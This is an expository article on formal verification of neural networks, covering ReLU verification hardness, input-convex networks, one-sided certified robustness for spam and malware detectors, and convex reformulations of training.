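# Can convex or exactly solvable network components make learned behaviour easier to verify?

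## What it means to verify a neural network, and why it is hard

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that a trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in some set. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many at once. For ordinary networks, such proofs can take a great deal of computation, and no known method is fast in every case. One response is to build the whole network, its training, or its last stage from optimisation problems that a computer can solve exactly. The other is to leave the network alone and write better proof software.

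The choice matters particularly for two kinds of network, reward models and policies. A reward model learns to score behaviour, often from human comparisons, and developers use its scores to train or select another system. A policy is a function from situations to actions, such as the controller of a robot. Both can make serious errors in a region of inputs that no test reached.

### Specifications and margins

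A network computes in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result $z$. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU) network, that function is $\max(0, z)$. A unit is "on" when $z$ is positive and outputs $z$; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

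A specification is the property to prove, in the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls the condition on inputs the precondition and the condition on outputs the postcondition. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot's controller must not output "right" in any state with an obstacle on the right. In another, an aircraft collision-avoidance network scores each possible manoeuvre and picks the one with the lowest score. If an intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than the aircraft, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition.

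Specifications of this sort capture only part of what people want. Nobody can write down a formula for "recognises cats", which is why people train networks to do it. Albarghouthi, like some others in the field, holds that choosing the specification is harder than verifying it. There is no formula for good behaviour either, so a provable property of a reward model will be something narrower, for example that more of a stated harm never raises the score.

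The margin measures how far a network's output is from violating the specification. For a classifier, it is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. For a rule with a threshold, it is the distance from the output to the threshold, counted as positive on the permitted side. The specification holds at an input if the margin there is positive, so verifying the network means finding the smallest margin over the whole input set. If that minimum is positive, the specification holds for every input in the set, and if it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

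A small case shows the procedure. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with two inputs and three ReLUs that computes the larger of its inputs:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\, x_2) - \max(0,\, -x_2).$$

Suppose the inputs are two hazard readings between 0 and 1, and the output is a danger score. The specification is that the score exceeds 0.4 whenever the readings add up to at least 1, so the margin is $\max(x_1, x_2) - 0.4$. Since no reading is negative, the second unit always outputs $x_2$ and the third always outputs zero, so only the first unit can switch between active and inactive. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the output is $x_1$, which is at least 0.5 when the readings add up to at least 1. If $x_1 \le x_2$, the output is $x_2$, which is also at least 0.5. The minimum margin is therefore 0.1, at the point (0.5, 0.5), and the specification holds.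 If the threshold were 0.6, that point would be a counterexample.

### Convexity

Each of the two cases in the example is a linear program, a problem of minimising a linear function over a set defined by linear inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Linear programs belong to a larger family of tractable problems, in which both the set and the function are convex.

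A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A box is convex and a ring is not. A function $f$ is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points, or in symbols

$$f\big((1-t)x + ty\big) \le (1-t)f(x) + t f(y) \quad \text{for all } t \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Linear functions are convex, bowls are convex, and so is the larger of two convex functions, which makes the danger score above convex.

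For a convex function on a convex set, every local minimum is also a global minimum. Suppose $x$ is a local minimum but some point $y$ in the set is lower. The segment from $x$ to $y$ lies in the set, and along it the function stays on or below a line that slopes down from $f(x)$ to $f(y)$. Points on the segment arbitrarily close to $x$ are then lower than $x$, which contradicts the assumption that $x$ is a local minimum. A program that goes downhill until it can go no further has therefore found the global minimum. On a non-convex function, the same program may stop at a local minimum when a lower one exists elsewhere, and this can't be determined from the function's values near the stopping point.

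Convex functions also satisfy the tangent-plane inequality. If $g$ is the gradient of $f$ at $x$, then for every $y$

$$f(y) \ge f(x) + g \cdot (y - x).$$

At a kink, where there is no gradient, $g$ can be the slope of any plane that touches the graph at $x$ and stays below it. The function's value and slope at one point therefore give a lower bound everywhere. In the danger-score example, the slope (0.5, 0.5) at the point (0.5, 0.5) gives $\max(y_1, y_2) \ge (y_1 + y_2)/2$, meaning that the larger of two numbers is at least their average. So if the readings sum to at least 1, the score is at least 0.5, which proves the specification without splitting it into cases. The inequality is a certificate, an object that is quick to check and establishes a property for every input in a set. Planes below the graph give only lower bounds, and upper bounds on a convex function can remain hard to prove.

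### Why general networks are hard

The example had one undecided unit and hence two cases, and each further undecided unit doubles the number of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who introduced the early and influential verifier *Reluplex*, point out that a naive encoding of a network with $n$ ReLUs can produce $2^n$ sub-problems. Each sub-problem is easy because it is convex once every unit has a fixed state. But their test networks had 300 ReLUs each, and $2^{300}$ is more than $10^{90}$. The difficulty comes entirely from the switching, since without the ReLUs, as Bollig notes, the whole question becomes one linear program.

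A cleverer method might avoid the enumeration, but there is strong evidence that none does so in every case. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem it is easy to check a proposed solution, here a counterexample, yet nobody has a polynomial-time method for finding one, and such a method for any single NP-complete problem would give one for them all. (Proving that no counterexample exists is the mirror-image task, which complexity theorists call coNP-complete.)

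Bollig sets out a proof that starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula (for example, "A or B or not C") is true. Let each input $r$ stand for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - r_1 - r_2 - r_3)$ equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0, so one ReLU evaluates one clause. For a negated variable, $1 - r$ replaces $r$. The network adds up the clauses. Another pair of ReLUs per input computes $|r - 0.5| - 0.5$, which is zero only when $r$ is exactly 0 or 1, to rule out fractional inputs. The network can then output "all clauses true, all checks zero" exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

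Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, which is the simplest form a reward model could take. Their construction assigns an input to each node of a graph. For every edge, the network takes the absolute difference between the inputs at its two ends, multiplies it by the edge's weight, which may be negative, and adds up the results. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the output is the total weight of the edges between nodes with input 0 and nodes with input 1. The output can exceed zero for some input exactly when the nodes can be split into two groups so that the edges between them have positive total weight, and deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete. Halving all the inputs halves the output, so if a positive value exists anywhere,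 one exists arbitrarily close to the origin. Shifting the constants moves the construction to any other point. Restricting the inputs to a smaller set therefore doesn't make verification easy in general, because the result holds for every set that contains a ball, however small.

A network with few inputs and few units per layer can still be hard to verify if its depth is unlimited. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies deep networks whose only input is a real number between 0 and 1. Verifying them takes polynomial time with one unit per layer and is NP-complete with four; the cases of two and three are open. The NP-completeness proof encodes a list of true/false choices in the digits of the input, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, and successive layers read the digits one at a time. The paper also shows that approximating the worst-case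 output of narrow networks to within a certain constant error is NP-hard, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends this result to networks of width 6 with activation functions other than ReLU.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hardness of verification does not depend on an exact arrangement of weights that would be unlikely in practice. This differs from the simplex method for linear programs, which is slow on contrived examples but fast once small random errors disturb them. When independent Gaussian noise of size $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, is added to every weight and constant of worst-case networks with weights between −1 and 1, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all of them unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which few complexity theorists believe. The proof converts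 a formula with $m$ clauses into a network whose worst-case output is above or below the threshold by $m/60$. The combined effect of the noise is also proportional to $m$, but with a smaller constant, so the correct answer stays the same with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$.

### What hardness implies in practice

All these theorems are about the worst case. Under standard assumptions, they rule out a verification method that is fast on every network, but they don't determine how long it takes to verify any particular trained network. Soltanalian states that the noise result predicts nothing about networks trained on real data, and that polynomial methods may well exist for special architectures, for networks with few undecided units, or where training has produced large margins. The case for solvable components starts from the possibility of such exceptions.

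In 2017, Katz and colleagues applied their verifier to 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks and proved several properties, including that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The new verifier could handle 300 units because many ReLUs did not affect the property being checked, so the search could ignore them.

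Many of the lower bounds behind statements that verification "needs exponential time" assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in $2^{o(n)}$ steps. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis, as does a result that OpenAI announced the same month, so those bounds are no longer supported. The NP-completeness results don't depend on the hypothesis and still hold. Verification in practice is also unaffected. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

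Verifiers handle this hardness in two ways. A complete verifier always settles the question if it has enough time, usually by splitting into cases. An incomplete verifier uses a quickly computed lower bound on the margin and returns "unknown" if the bound is not positive. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between worst-case exponential search and a polynomial-time relaxation. The crudest incomplete method tracks only the range of each unit. On the danger-score network, the first two units lie between 0 and 1 and the third is 0, so the output lies between 0 and 2, and the margin is at least −0.4. The method therefore returns "unknown", even though the true minimum margin is 0.1.

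The yearly competition for these tools reflects the same limits. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), every problem has a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers also had to tighten their checks on counterexamples, because many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic while the network runs in rounded arithmetic. This difference may invalidate a proof whose margin is near zero, but not one with a comfortable margin.

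### Three guarantees and four positions

People who ask for a "provable" network may want any of three guarantees. A guarantee about behaviour means that the trained function meets a specification on every input in a set, which is verification as described so far. A guarantee about training means that no other setting of the parameters would fit the data better. A guarantee about each output means that it always satisfies a constraint, such as a limit on a robot's commanded speed, whatever the rest of the network computes.

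None of these guarantees implies the others. A reward model with provably optimal parameters is the best fit to its human comparisons, but if those comparisons are misleading, it will score bad behaviour highly. A controller whose last step caps its speed at the limit will stay within the limit even when it drives in the wrong direction. A poorly trained network may still satisfy every specification that anyone thinks to check. Much of the disagreement over solvable components is about which guarantee a design provides and which one its users needed.

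There are four main positions. Advocates of convex networks constrain the weights so that the output is a convex function of the input, which lets a solver find the exact minimum over a convex input set. Advocates of exact training rewrite the training problem of certain ReLU networks as a convex problem with the same optimal value, so that a solver can prove the fit is optimal. A third group uses a large ordinary network to compute features and makes only the final stage exactly solvable, either when learning its parameters or when choosing an output under constraints. Defenders of unrestricted architectures prefer to keep the flexibility of ordinary networks and work on stronger verifiers and on training methods that make networks easier to verify.

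## The case for networks that are convex in their input

A ReLU network can be non-convex in its input only if some hidden unit feeds a later layer through a negative weight. Each first-layer unit is a convex function of the input, and sums of convex functions are convex, but multiplying a convex function by a negative number makes it concave. In *Input Convex Neural Networks*, Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016) forbade such weights and changed little else in the network. A solver can find the exact minimum output of the resulting input-convex neural network (ICNN) over a convex set of inputs, and the network's value and slope at one input can certify a region around that input.

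### Building a convex network

An ICNN with input $x$ computes its layers in turn:

$$z_{i+1} = \sigma\big(W_i z_i + S_i x + b_i\big), \qquad f(x) = z_k.$$

Here $z_i$ holds the values of layer $i$, $W_i$ the weights from that layer to the next, $S_i$ a second set of weights applied directly to the input, and $b_i$ the constants. The first layer has no hidden layer before it, so $W_0 = 0$. Every entry of every $W_i$ must be zero or more, and the activation $\sigma$ must be convex and never decrease. ReLUs and the identity function, which is usually used in the output layer, both meet this condition. The entries of $S_i$ and $b_i$ can have either sign.

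The proof of convexity goes up through the layers. Suppose every unit in layer $i$ is a convex function of $x$. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and adding the linear term $S_i x + b_i$ doesn't change that, so the quantity $h$ that enters each unit of the next layer is convex. Then, for any two inputs $x$ and $y$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(h((1-t)x + ty)\big) \le \sigma\big((1-t)h(x) + t\,h(y)\big) \le (1-t)\,\sigma(h(x)) + t\,\sigma(h(y)).$$

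The first step holds because $h$ is convex and $\sigma$ never decreases, and the second because $\sigma$ is convex. So the units of layer $i+1$ are convex. The first layer starts from linear functions, which are convex, so by induction the output is convex too.

The direct weights from the input restore some of what the sign condition removes. An ordinary network can carry an input to a later layer by splitting it into two hidden units, $x = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, but this requires a negative weight on the second. The danger-score network in the previous section rebuilt $x_2$ this way, so it violates the sign condition even though its function is convex, which shows that the condition is sufficient for convexity but not necessary. An ICNN takes $x_2$ directly from the input, so it needs only one hidden unit to compute $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$.

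To train an ICNN, developers usually take an ordinary gradient step and then set any forbidden negative weights to zero. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026) note in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* that this can slow training, because the clipping undoes part of each step. Amos and colleagues stress that training is still a non-convex problem, because the network is convex in its input but not in its weights. Training is therefore not guaranteed to find the best weights. Amos and colleagues also define partially input-convex networks, which are convex in some inputs, such as a robot's action, and unrestricted in the others.

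### Finding the lowest output

A small ICNN with two hidden units will serve as the example from here on:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 2\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

Suppose it scores files by two features, each between 0 and 1, and a detector flags a file when the score is positive. The specification is that the score is at least 0.1 whenever $x_1 \ge 0.6$. To check it, introduce one variable per hidden unit and minimise $z_1 + 2z_2$ subject to

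$$z_1 \ge x_1 + x_2 - 1, \quad z_1 \ge 0, \quad z_2 \ge x_1 - x_2, \quad z_2 \ge 0, \quad 0.6 \le x_1 \le 1, \quad 0 \le x_2 \le 1.$$

This is a linear program. It allows $z_1$ and $z_2$ to be larger than the true outputs of the two units, though never smaller. Both have positive weights in the total, so any excess raises the total, and at the minimum there is none. The minimum is 0.2, at the point (0.6, 0.6), and the specification holds. The bound is easy to confirm by adding up three of the constraints, counting $z_2 \ge 0$ as one of them:

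$$z_1 + 2z_2 \ge (x_1 + x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - x_2) + 0 = 2x_1 - 1 \ge 0.2.$$

Linear-programming solvers find the multipliers for such a sum as they work, so they can return a certificate along with the answer.

Liu and colleagues prove by induction that the same replacement works at any depth. In the first layer, each variable is at least as large as the true output of its unit. If this holds for one layer, it also holds for the next, because the weights between them are non-negative and a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises. The final variable therefore can't be less than the network's true output at that input, and the two are equal when every variable equals its unit's true output. Minimising over the inputs as well as the variables then gives the network's true minimum over any polytope (a bounded set defined by linear inequalities).

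With unrestricted weights, the induction fails at the first negative weight, because a variable that is too large then makes the output too small. Liu and colleagues fitted $x^2$ between −2 and 2 with an ordinary network and an ICNN, each with two hidden layers of four units, and solved the relaxed problem at closely spaced points. The relaxed minimum was well below the true output for the ordinary network but equal to it at every point for the ICNN. An incomplete verifier that relies on this kind of relaxation may have to return "unknown" on an ordinary network, whereas on an ICNN the relaxation gives a definite answer in polynomial time.

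The exactness depends on minimising the network's output. If a problem instead rewards a larger output, the inequalities leave slack, and the solver can report a value that the ICNN never produces. For such cases, Liu and colleagues developed a branch-and-bound algorithm, which splits the input range into smaller boxes and bounds the network on each. In case studies on food aid, oil-well routing and wine blending, ICNNs matched the accuracy of ordinary networks and led to faster solutions. Liu and colleagues recommend ICNNs only where the relationship is convex, concave or nearly so. To test for this, they suggest training a small ordinary network and two small ICNNs, one on the data and one on the data with the sign flipped, and comparing their accuracy on held-out examples.

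Amos and colleagues, who had published the linear program a decade earlier, did not consider it practical for large networks. It needs a variable for every hidden unit, and standard solvers invert large matrices and make little use of the graphics processors that make neural networks fast. Their paper instead uses tangent planes, adding one each time the network is evaluated. At each point, the highest plane so far gives a lower bound on the function, and the method next evaluates the network where this bound is lowest. The error in the best value found is at most the gap between that value and the lowest point of the bound, although in practice they usually just stopped after five rounds.

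Kinks also cause difficulty, because the minimum of a piecewise-linear function usually lies at a kink. At (0.6, 0.6), the second unit of the example is exactly at its switching point. Standard software treats the unit as off there and returns the slope (1, 1), which wrongly suggests that reducing $x_2$ would lower the score. Reducing $x_2$ would switch the unit on and raise the score. The valid slopes at that point run from (1, 1) to (3, −1). They include (2, 0), and the tangent plane with that slope proves that no point with $x_1 \ge 0.6$ scores below 0.2. *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) develops solvers for ICNNs that also contain quadratic and norm terms, and these solvers use the whole set of valid slopes. On a group of problems designed to be difficult, gradient descent with the slopes from standard software certified none of its answers,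 while the paper's main method certified all of its own, in about half a second each. On ordinary problems both methods certified all their answers, and the new method was about ten times as fast.

### A certified distance from one evaluation

The linear program applies to a fixed set of inputs. Someone defending a spam filter wants to know instead how much a spammer would have to change a flagged email before the filter lets it through. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) answer this question with a formula in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*.

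Their feature-convex classifier applies a fixed function $\varphi$, the feature map, and then an ICNN $g$. It flags the input $x$ if $g(\varphi(x)) > 0$. The feature map must have a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The feature map can be the identity, which has $L = 1$. The inputs that a plain ICNN leaves unflagged always form a convex set, and a feature map relaxes that restriction.

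The size of a change $\delta$ depends on the norm. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. Each norm has a dual norm, written $\|v\|_*$, which is the most that a linear function with slope $v$ can change over a step of size 1. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are dual to each other, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual.

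Let $v$ be the gradient of $g$ at $\varphi(x)$. The tangent-plane inequality gives a lower bound on the score after any change, and the definitions of the dual norm and of $L$ simplify it:

$$\begin{aligned} g(\varphi(x+\delta)) &\ge g(\varphi(x)) + v \cdot \big(\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x)\big) \\ &\ge g(\varphi(x)) - \|v\|_* \, \|\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x)\| \\ &\ge g(\varphi(x)) - L\,\|v\|_*\,\|\delta\|. \end{aligned}$$

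The last line is positive, and the input stays flagged, as long as

$$\|\delta\| < r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{L\,\|v\|_*}.$$

The certified radius $r(x)$ grows with the score and shrinks with the steepness of the function. Computing it takes one evaluation of the network and one of its gradient, and the same two evaluations work for every norm.

In the example, with the identity as the feature map, both units are on at the point (1, 0.5). They contribute 0.5 and 1, so the score is 1.5. The gradient is $(1, 1) + 2(1, -1) = (3, -1)$, which has Euclidean length $\sqrt{10}$. The certified Euclidean radius is therefore $1.5/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.474.

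The true distance to the nearest unflagged point is 0.5. A point has a score of zero only if $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ and $x_1 \le x_2$, which together imply $x_1 \le 0.5$. Every unflagged point is therefore at least 0.5 away, and (0.5, 0.5) is exactly that far. The certificate is slightly smaller because the tangent plane reaches zero at (0.55, 0.65), where the second unit has switched off and the actual score is still 0.2. The true distance is also 0.5 in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. The certificate is exact for $\ell_1$, at 1.5/3 = 0.5, and gives 1.5/4 = 0.375 for $\ell_\infty$.

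An older and more general method also gets a radius from a single evaluation, using networks whose Lipschitz constant is known by construction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on these networks. For a single score with a threshold at zero, the certificate is the size of the score divided by the constant. It needs no convexity and covers inputs on both sides of the threshold. But the constant must cover the steepest slope anywhere, while the convex certificate uses only the slope at $x$. At the point (0.75, 1.25), the example's score is 1 and its slope is (1, 1), so the convex certificate is $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.707, which is the true distance. Dividing by the steepest slope anywhere, $\sqrt{10}$, would give a radius of only 0.316.

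The slope of a convex function at $x$ limits how far the function can fall as we move away from $x$, because along any straight line that leads downhill from $x$, the descent may level off but never gets steeper. A non-convex function might drop sharply just beyond $x$, so its slope at $x$ doesn't guarantee anything about its values at nearby points.

### Why only one class gets a certificate

For an unflagged input, the defender would need to show that the score stays at or below zero nearby. That requires an upper bound, but a tangent plane gives only a lower bound. At (0.4, 0.45), both units of the example are off, and the score and slope are zero. The tangent plane there is flat, so it does not show that the detector flags (0.5, 0.4), about 0.11 away, with a score of 0.2.

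Developers can choose which class to protect by flipping the sign of the network's output, but they have to choose before training and can't protect both. Giving each class its own convex score doesn't help, because the decision then depends on the difference between two convex functions, which may be neither convex nor concave. With several classes, Pfrommer and colleagues suggest a convex score for the protected class and concave scores for the rest, so that the protected class's score minus any other is convex. Developers could also use a feature-convex classifier to separate the protected class from everything else, then an ordinary network to distinguish between the remaining classes.

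Pfrommer (2023) argues in *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, a plain-language account of the work, that a guarantee for one class is often enough. A scammer writing a phishing email wants the filter to pass a bad message and has no interest in making it block a good one. The same is true of malware, financial fraud, fake news and social media bots. The argument is convincing for these cases, but it assumes that no adversary will attack the unprotected class, as a competitor would by trying to get a company's legitimate newsletters sent to the spam folder.

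Training against a reward model moves a policy towards whatever scores highly, so the dangerous error is a high score for bad behaviour. If developers define the reward as the negative of an ICNN, a linear program can find the exact highest reward over any polytope of inputs, so they can prove that nothing in a set of bad behaviours scores above some limit. They would have to describe that set with linear inequalities on the model's inputs, which is plausible for speeds and distances but much less so for text.

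A certificate also doesn't show that the decision was right. As Brau and colleagues point out, it establishes only that a prediction is stable, so a model that is confidently wrong at an input stays wrong throughout the certified region. A feature-convex spam filter can certify a large radius around a legitimate email that it wrongly flags, and it certifies no radius around a spam email that it misses. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

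### What the experiments found

Pfrommer and colleagues tested feature-convex classifiers on four two-class problems. Two used small greyscale images, one with handwritten 3s and 8s from the MNIST dataset and the other with shirts and T-shirts from Fashion-MNIST. The third used colour photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. The fourth used Malimg, a collection of malware files converted to 512 × 512 images, with one pixel per byte.

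For MNIST and Malimg, the network was a plain ICNN with hidden layers of 200 and 50 units. The Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were convolutional, and the CIFAR-10 network also used the feature map $\varphi(x) = (x - \mu,\ |x - \mu|)$, where $\mu$ is the dataset's average colour. The Lipschitz constant of $\varphi$ is at most 2 for $\ell_1$, $\sqrt{2}$ for $\ell_2$ and 1 for $\ell_\infty$. The network combined with $\varphi$ is no longer convex in the pixels, so the linear program doesn't apply, but the radius formula still does. Training also penalised steep gradients, which enlarges the radii but slightly lowers accuracy.

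A detector that flags everything has an unlimited radius but is useless. To compare one-sided classifiers fairly, the authors therefore set each classifier's threshold so that it was about equally accurate on both classes before any attack.

They compared their method with several others. Randomised smoothing classifies thousands of noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, which gives a certificate that holds with high probability. Splitting noise is a related deterministic method for the $\ell_1$ norm. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2021 and 2022 verification competitions, bounds each layer's values and, where those bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. Cayley layers and $\ell_\infty$-distance networks have known Lipschitz constants, in the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms respectively. The average time to certify one input, in seconds, was as follows.

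| Method | MNIST | Malimg | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Randomised smoothing (Gaussian noise) | 2.16 | 111.9 | 2.41 | 5.78 |
| Splitting noise | 0.60 | 994.5 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| α,β-CROWN (one radius) | 6.09 | 6.14 | 6.43 | 9.13 |
| Cayley layers | 0.0005 | not run | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| $\ell_\infty$-distance network | 0.14 | not run | 0.12 | not run |

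The feature-convex classifier was about 1,300 to 38,000 times faster than Gaussian smoothing and about 2,000 to 5,000 times faster than α,β-CROWN, though Cayley layers were faster on MNIST. Its $\ell_1$ radii were similar to or larger than those of every other method on all four datasets, and on Malimg they were about a hundred times as large as those from smoothing. The classifier does best in $\ell_1$ because the formula for that radius divides by the largest entry of the gradient, which tends to shrink as an image gets more pixels and each one matters less. The $\ell_\infty$ formula divides by the sum of all the entries, which grows with the number of pixels.

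In the other norms, the results were respectable but no better than those of competing methods. The $\ell_2$ radii were generally slightly smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing. In $\ell_\infty$, the distance networks did clearly better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, although they did no better than chance on cats and dogs.

The comparison with α,β-CROWN, the only method to rival the convex classifier in $\ell_1$, is less informative than it looks in the table. To keep α,β-CROWN's running time manageable, the authors ran it on networks with a single hidden layer of 200 units and set a limit of 30 seconds. They had also trained those networks to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes. The timings are solid evidence that convex certificates are fast to compute, but they show much less about how a convex classifier compares with the best ordinary network that a modern verifier can handle.

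The malware result also needs careful reading. Licensing rules generally prevent researchers from sharing clean programs, so the main experiment separates one large malware family, Allaple.A, from a mixture of 24 others, and certifies the mixture. An $\ell_1$ radius of $r$ means that an attacker could rewrite any $r$ bytes of a file without escaping detection. But an attacker can also reorder unrelated instructions, which changes much of the file but not what the program does, so the authors describe the result as illustrative.

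Accuracy before any attack was high for all methods on MNIST and Malimg, but the convex networks were less accurate on photographs. Without the feature map or the usual random crops and flips of the training images, the cats-and-dogs classifier reached 73.4% accuracy on its training data and 57.3% on test data, where guessing would give 50%. The authors prove that some ICNN fits those training images perfectly, but leave how to train one as an open problem. Adding the feature map raised accuracy and generally reduced the radii.

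### Successors and rivals

*Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2023), by three of the same authors, removes the restriction to a single convex function. It studies functions that are the minimum of several convex pieces, each the maximum of several linear functions. Such a function need not be convex, but its lowest value over a convex set is still easy to find by minimizing each piece and taking the lowest result. The paper combines these minimizations into one convex problem whose solution is an exact worst-case attack. The guarantee is again one-sided.

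Every ReLU network has a representation of this kind, but converting a network to it may be slow. Solving the convex problem takes polynomial time in the number of pieces, so a conversion that was always fast would give a fast verifier for all ReLU networks, which the hardness results rule out unless P = NP. The method is therefore most useful for networks that have a compact min-max form from the start.

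One-sided protection doesn't require convexity either. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) defines certified radii that count only the costly mistakes, such as classifying a malignant tumour as benign, and computes them by smoothing an ordinary classifier. For malware, Giri, Asmitha and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, also use smoothing, but they randomly delete features as well as adding noise. Both methods work with ordinary networks, but they need many evaluations per input and their guarantees are only probabilistic. The difference between three milliseconds and two minutes per input may determine which method is practical for a system that checks millions of files a day, but it hardly matters for a single medical scan.

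A small change is harder to define for text. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) examine guardrail classifiers, which screen the prompts and replies of language models for harmful content. A small change in a prompt's numerical encoding has no consistent meaning, so a certified radius around the prompt would mean little. The researchers instead draw a convex region around the classifier's internal representations of known harmful prompts, then use a verifier to check whether the classifier marks everything in the region as harmful. The region is convex, but the classifiers are ordinary models based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. When the region was a box, the verifier found a counterexample in every configuration, even though all three classifiers had scored well in conventional tests. Each counterexample is a point in the space of representations, and there may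 be no actual prompt that produces it.

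## The case for training that provably reaches the best solution

Training an input-convex network is still a non-convex problem and may end at poor weights. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, rewrote the training problem of an ordinary network with one hidden layer of ReLUs as a convex problem, so that a solver can find the best weights and prove that they are optimal. The trained network does not have to be a convex function of its input.

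### From the network to a convex program

Let $X$ be a table of $n$ training examples, one per row, with $d$ numbers each, and let $y$ list their $n$ targets. A network with $m$ hidden units computes $f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j \max(0,\, x \cdot u_j)$. (To give the units constants, developers add a coordinate that always equals 1.) Training minimises

$$\frac12\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^m \alpha_j (Xu_j)_+ - y\Big\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^m \big(\|u_j\|^2 + \alpha_j^2\big),$$

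where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative entries with zero. The last term is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The problem is non-convex for two reasons: the ReLU, and the product of $\alpha_j$ and $u_j$.

To remove the ReLU, record which training examples switch a unit on. Put a 1 for each such example and a 0 for each of the others on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. This is the unit's activation pattern, and $(Xu)_+ = DXu$. There are infinitely many possible weight vectors but only finitely many patterns, $D_1, \dots, D_P$. The weights that produce pattern $D_i$ satisfy

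$$(2D_i - I)Xu \ge 0,$$

which requires $x \cdot u \ge 0$ for the examples that are on and $x \cdot u \le 0$ for those that are off. These linear inequalities define a convex cone, a convex set that contains every positive multiple of its members. Inside one cone, the unit's outputs on the training data are linear in its weights.

We can remove the product because $c\max(0, z) = \max(0, cz)$ for any $c \ge 0$. A unit with a positive output weight $\alpha$ therefore computes the same function as a unit with weights $v = \alpha u$ and output weight 1. For a given $v$, the choice of $\alpha$ and $u$ affects only the weight decay penalty. Since $\frac12(\|u\|^2 + \alpha^2) \ge \alpha\|u\| = \|v\|$, the smallest penalty is $\beta\|v\|$. A unit with a negative output weight is replaced by one with weights $w = |\alpha|u$, whose output the network subtracts.

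Units with the same pattern and the same sign can also merge. The sum of their vectors stays in the cone and gives the same outputs on the training data, and its length is at most the sum of their lengths. One vector per pattern and sign is therefore enough, and the training problem becomes

$$\min_{v_i,\, w_i}\ \frac12\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^P D_iX(v_i - w_i) - y\Big\|^2 + \beta\sum_{i=1}^P\big(\|v_i\| + \|w_i\|\big)$$

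with every $v_i$ and $w_i$ in the cone of pattern $i$. This is a convex problem with linear constraints. The penalty on whole vectors tends to set most of them to exactly zero, so some researchers read the solution as a sparse model.

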